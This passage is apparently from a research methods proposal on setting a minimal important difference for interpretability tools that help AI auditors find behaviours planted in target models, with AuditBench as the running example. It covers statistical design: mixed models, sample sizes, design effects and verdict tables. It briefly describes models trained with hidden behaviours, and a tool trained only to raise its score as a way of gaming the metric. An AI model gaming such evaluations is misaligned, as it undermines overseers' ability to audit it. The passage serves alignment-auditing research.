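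The remaining terms are random effects, which means that the analysis treats the tested behaviours and models as samples from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. The term u describes how easy a behaviour is to find, and v describes how easy a particular target model is compared with others that have the same behaviour. The terms u′ and v′ allow a better score to help more with some behaviours and target models than with others. Lukassen and colleagues used a simpler statistical model of this kind for their main analysis, with a random effect for each test case but none for differences in how much the explanations helped.

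To find the MID, the researchers would use the fitted model to predict success for every behaviour and target model at each score, then average the predictions. The MID is the gain in score that raises this average by 5 points. They shouldn't calculate it from β₂ alone, because β₂ describes the curve for a typical target model, and the curve averaged over easy and hard targets is flatter.

The predictive method from clinical research would not work as well, because its threshold depends on the overall success rate. This is true even when the anchor is objective. *Clinically meaningful changes in functional independence among older patients with subacute stroke*, for example, uses whether a patient went home from hospital. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the rise in success in advance.

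The study should report a 95% confidence interval for the MID, as *Minimal important change (MIC)* (Terwee, Peipert and colleagues, 2021) recommends for clinical thresholds. The paper also recommends including at least 100 patients, about half of whom improve. The nearest equivalent of a patient here is a target model, not a single audit. Targets on which auditors succeed about half the time are the most informative, because a better tool can't change the result if auditors always succeed or always fail.

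### When the important and detectable differences disagree

The researchers would also measure the score's minimal detectable change by repeating the evaluation of each version. If the minimal important difference is larger than the minimal detectable change, it serves as the threshold, and a gain between the two values is real but too small to matter.

The right approach is less obvious if the detectable change is larger than the MID. Because researchers can evaluate a tool many times, they should keep the MID where it is and describe a gain between the two values as unresolved until more repetitions bring the detectable change below that gain. *Responsiveness and minimal important change of the Family Reported Outcome Measure (FROM-16)*, a study of a questionnaire for patients' relatives, treats the anchor-based result as primary but uses the noise-based values to choose a threshold above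 measurement error. That makes sense for a questionnaire that a person fills in once.

### How many audits the study needs

Consider first a comparison of two quality levels. AuditBench's auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone, so suppose that the lower level adds nothing and the higher one raises success to 40.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level, the number of independent audits at each level is

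n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.355 × 0.645 + 0.405 × 0.595) / 0.05² ≈ 1,476

AuditBench tested each tool in 896 audits, 16 for each of its 56 models. That is enough to detect a rise of about 6.4 points if the audits are independent.

They aren't independent. AuditBench's auditor found some behaviours far more often than others, so much of the result depends on the target. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between targets. Suppose it is 0.3. If the two quality levels were tested on different target models, with 16 audits each, the researchers would have to multiply the number of audits by the design effect:

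1 + (16 − 1) × 0.3 = 5.5

Researchers would then need about 8,100 audits at each level, on more than 500 target models. Even a small correlation within items matters when each item is observed many times. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, found a within-item correlation of only 0.066, but it had about 133 observations of each item, so its 8,387 observations gave as much information as about 870 independent ones.

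Pairing has the opposite effect. If the auditor uses both levels on the same targets, the differences between easy and hard targets cancel out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired yes-or-no results, which replaces the sum p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) in the calculation above with

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

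where ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the requirement from 1,476 audits per level to 1,033, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 738. In 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15.

But a better tool may help much more on some targets than on others, and pairing can't remove that variation. The table shows how this variation affects the number of target models needed to detect the 5-point rise, assuming the same intraclass correlation of 0.3.

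| Standard deviation of the benefit between targets | Target models needed, 16 audits per level | Fewest target models, however many audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 65 | 1 |
| 5 points | 73 | 8 |
| 10 points | 96 | 32 |
| 15 points | 136 | 71 |

If the standard deviation is 15 points, no number of audits on 56 target models would be enough. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study with this problem. The researchers used a pilot to calculate how many pairs of results they needed, treating the pairs as independent. They later found design effects of 2.4 to 12.4 and acknowledged that the study's power depended on its number of tasks, 36, which they had not based on any calculation.

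AuditBench is limited most by its number of behaviours. The Qwen versions double the number of target models to 112 but still cover only 14 behaviours, and a tool that helps with one behaviour can be useless for another. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study with 20 test items, warns that the usual standard errors for clustered data are barely reliable with so few clusters. It would use them as its primary method only with at least 480 items.

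### What more behaviours would add

An MID study can estimate the curve more precisely than a comparison of two similar tools, because it compares five levels over a wide range of scores. Suppose the levels score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the curve has the invented slope of 4.2 used earlier. Success would rise from about 19% at the lowest level to 55% at the highest, and the MID for a rise in success from 35% to 40% would be 0.05.

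If a better score helped equally with every behaviour, 896 audits at each level would give a 95% confidence interval for the MID of about 0.046 to 0.057, ignoring differences in difficulty between targets. If the slope instead varied between behaviours with a standard deviation of 3, a better score would make audits less successful for about one behaviour in 12. The interval would then widen to 0.036 to 0.09 with 14 behaviours, but narrow to 0.041 to 0.068 with 42 behaviours and 840 audits at each level. Researchers with a fixed budget should therefore plant more behaviours and audit each target model less often.

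The five levels, the sham and the audits with no tool make seven set-ups. At 840 audits each, they would require 5,880 audits, about half as many as in AuditBench. The study would also include audits of harmless models and the CHIVE predictions. Training each of the 28 new behaviours into several models would be a large part of the work.

These formulas are only a first approximation because the real analysis has several sources of variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on testing which brands language models recommend, suggests simulation instead. The researcher generates artificial results with a known effect, analyses them with the planned mixed model, and counts how often the analysis detects the effect. A pilot can supply the starting success rate and the variation between targets, though Cook and colleagues warn that pilots are usually too small to show how large an effect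 to expect. The simulations should cover a range of assumptions, since planning for a 2.5-point rise instead of a 5-point rise, for example, would roughly quadruple the number of audits needed.

### Reporting a gain against the threshold

Once an MID exists, a paper could report each gain as above it, below it or unresolved. These three categories are a simpler version of Tanboga's six. The table uses an MID of 0.05 and invented gains.

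| Gain in score | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.10 | Above the MID |
| 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Below the MID |
| 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Unresolved |
| 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | Unresolved |

The first three gains are all statistically significant, although each gets a different verdict.

The MID is an estimate, and a careful report can allow for its uncertainty by converting the gain into a predicted change in audit success, combining the uncertainty in the gain with that in the curve, and comparing the result with the 5 points fixed in advance. In the earlier example, a rise in faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.88 added about 3 points of success. If the gain has a margin of error of 0.01 and the slope comes from the version of the study with 42 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in success is 1.8 to 4.4 points. The whole interval is under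 5 points, so the gain is below the threshold even with both sources of error included.

Farrag's decision rule tests whether an effect differs from zero and whether it is smaller than the smallest effect of interest, but it has no verdict for an effect that is clearly larger. For example, the odds ratio for project size was 1.35, and its 90% interval, from 1.18 to 1.55, lies above the threshold of 1.15. But the 95% interval starts at 1.15, so the choice of interval could decide whether the effect counts as large enough. An MID study should also fix that choice in advance.

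A small change in the analysis can also reverse a verdict. For the comparison between agents and people, Farrag had set a threshold of 1.25 for the ratio of the two trends. The ratio was 1.15, significantly below the threshold with a p-value of 0.0484. Leaving out accounts that looked like bots raised the p-value to 0.0505, so the result was no longer significant. Farrag reports the p-values and intervals for dozens of alternative analyses, so readers can see how easily the conclusion changes, which they couldn't do if the paper printed only "below the MID".

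### What could defeat the study

The curve might turn out to be flat. That result would still be useful if the confidence interval were narrow, but inconclusive if it were wide. If the slope were almost certainly no more than 1, for example, raising success from 35% to 40% would take a gain of at least 0.21, and researchers could stop treating gains of 0.03 as progress for auditors.

A more likely problem is that the MID goes out of date. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its output may matter less as AI agents become more capable. Suppose a new auditor finds 80% of the planted behaviours with an average tool. If the slope stays at 4.2, raising success to 85% takes a gain of 0.08. If the slope doubles, a gain of 0.04 is enough. Nobody can tell from the old study which will happen, so anyone who publishes an MID should state the auditor and the date.

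Researchers could check each new auditor without repeating the whole study. With 300 audits at the lowest quality level and 300 at the highest, they could estimate the new slope on the same behaviours to within about 0.9. They should keep some behaviours secret for these checks, because later auditors may have been trained on text about the public ones.

Developers might also reach the MID without helping auditors. The study could test for this by including a version of the tool trained only to raise its score, with no check that its explanations stayed readable. If auditors did much worse with it than the curve predicts, the MID would apply only to tools trained in the ordinary way, and anyone claiming a gain above it would have to show that their tool was trained that way.

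If the full study is too expensive, a panel of experienced auditors could set a provisional threshold. Terwee and colleagues describe a method in which patients compare short descriptions of two hypothetical patients and say whether the difference between them is important. Auditors could similarly compare outputs from two versions of a tool, without knowing the scores, and say whether the difference would change what they investigated next.

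Expert judgements can show that a threshold is unreasonable. Trigg and Bocell cite a project in which experts sorted differences between groups on a cancer questionnaire into trivial, small, medium and large. The 25-point benchmark implied by the FDA's draft guidance was above the level for a large effect on 11 of 12 scales, so applying it would have meant dismissing many differences that the experts considered substantial. But a panel can only judge how useful an explanation looks, which can be a poor guide to how useful it is. The puzzle solvers, for example, were equally happy with placebos. Researchers should therefore replace a panel's threshold with one based on audit results as soon as they have them.
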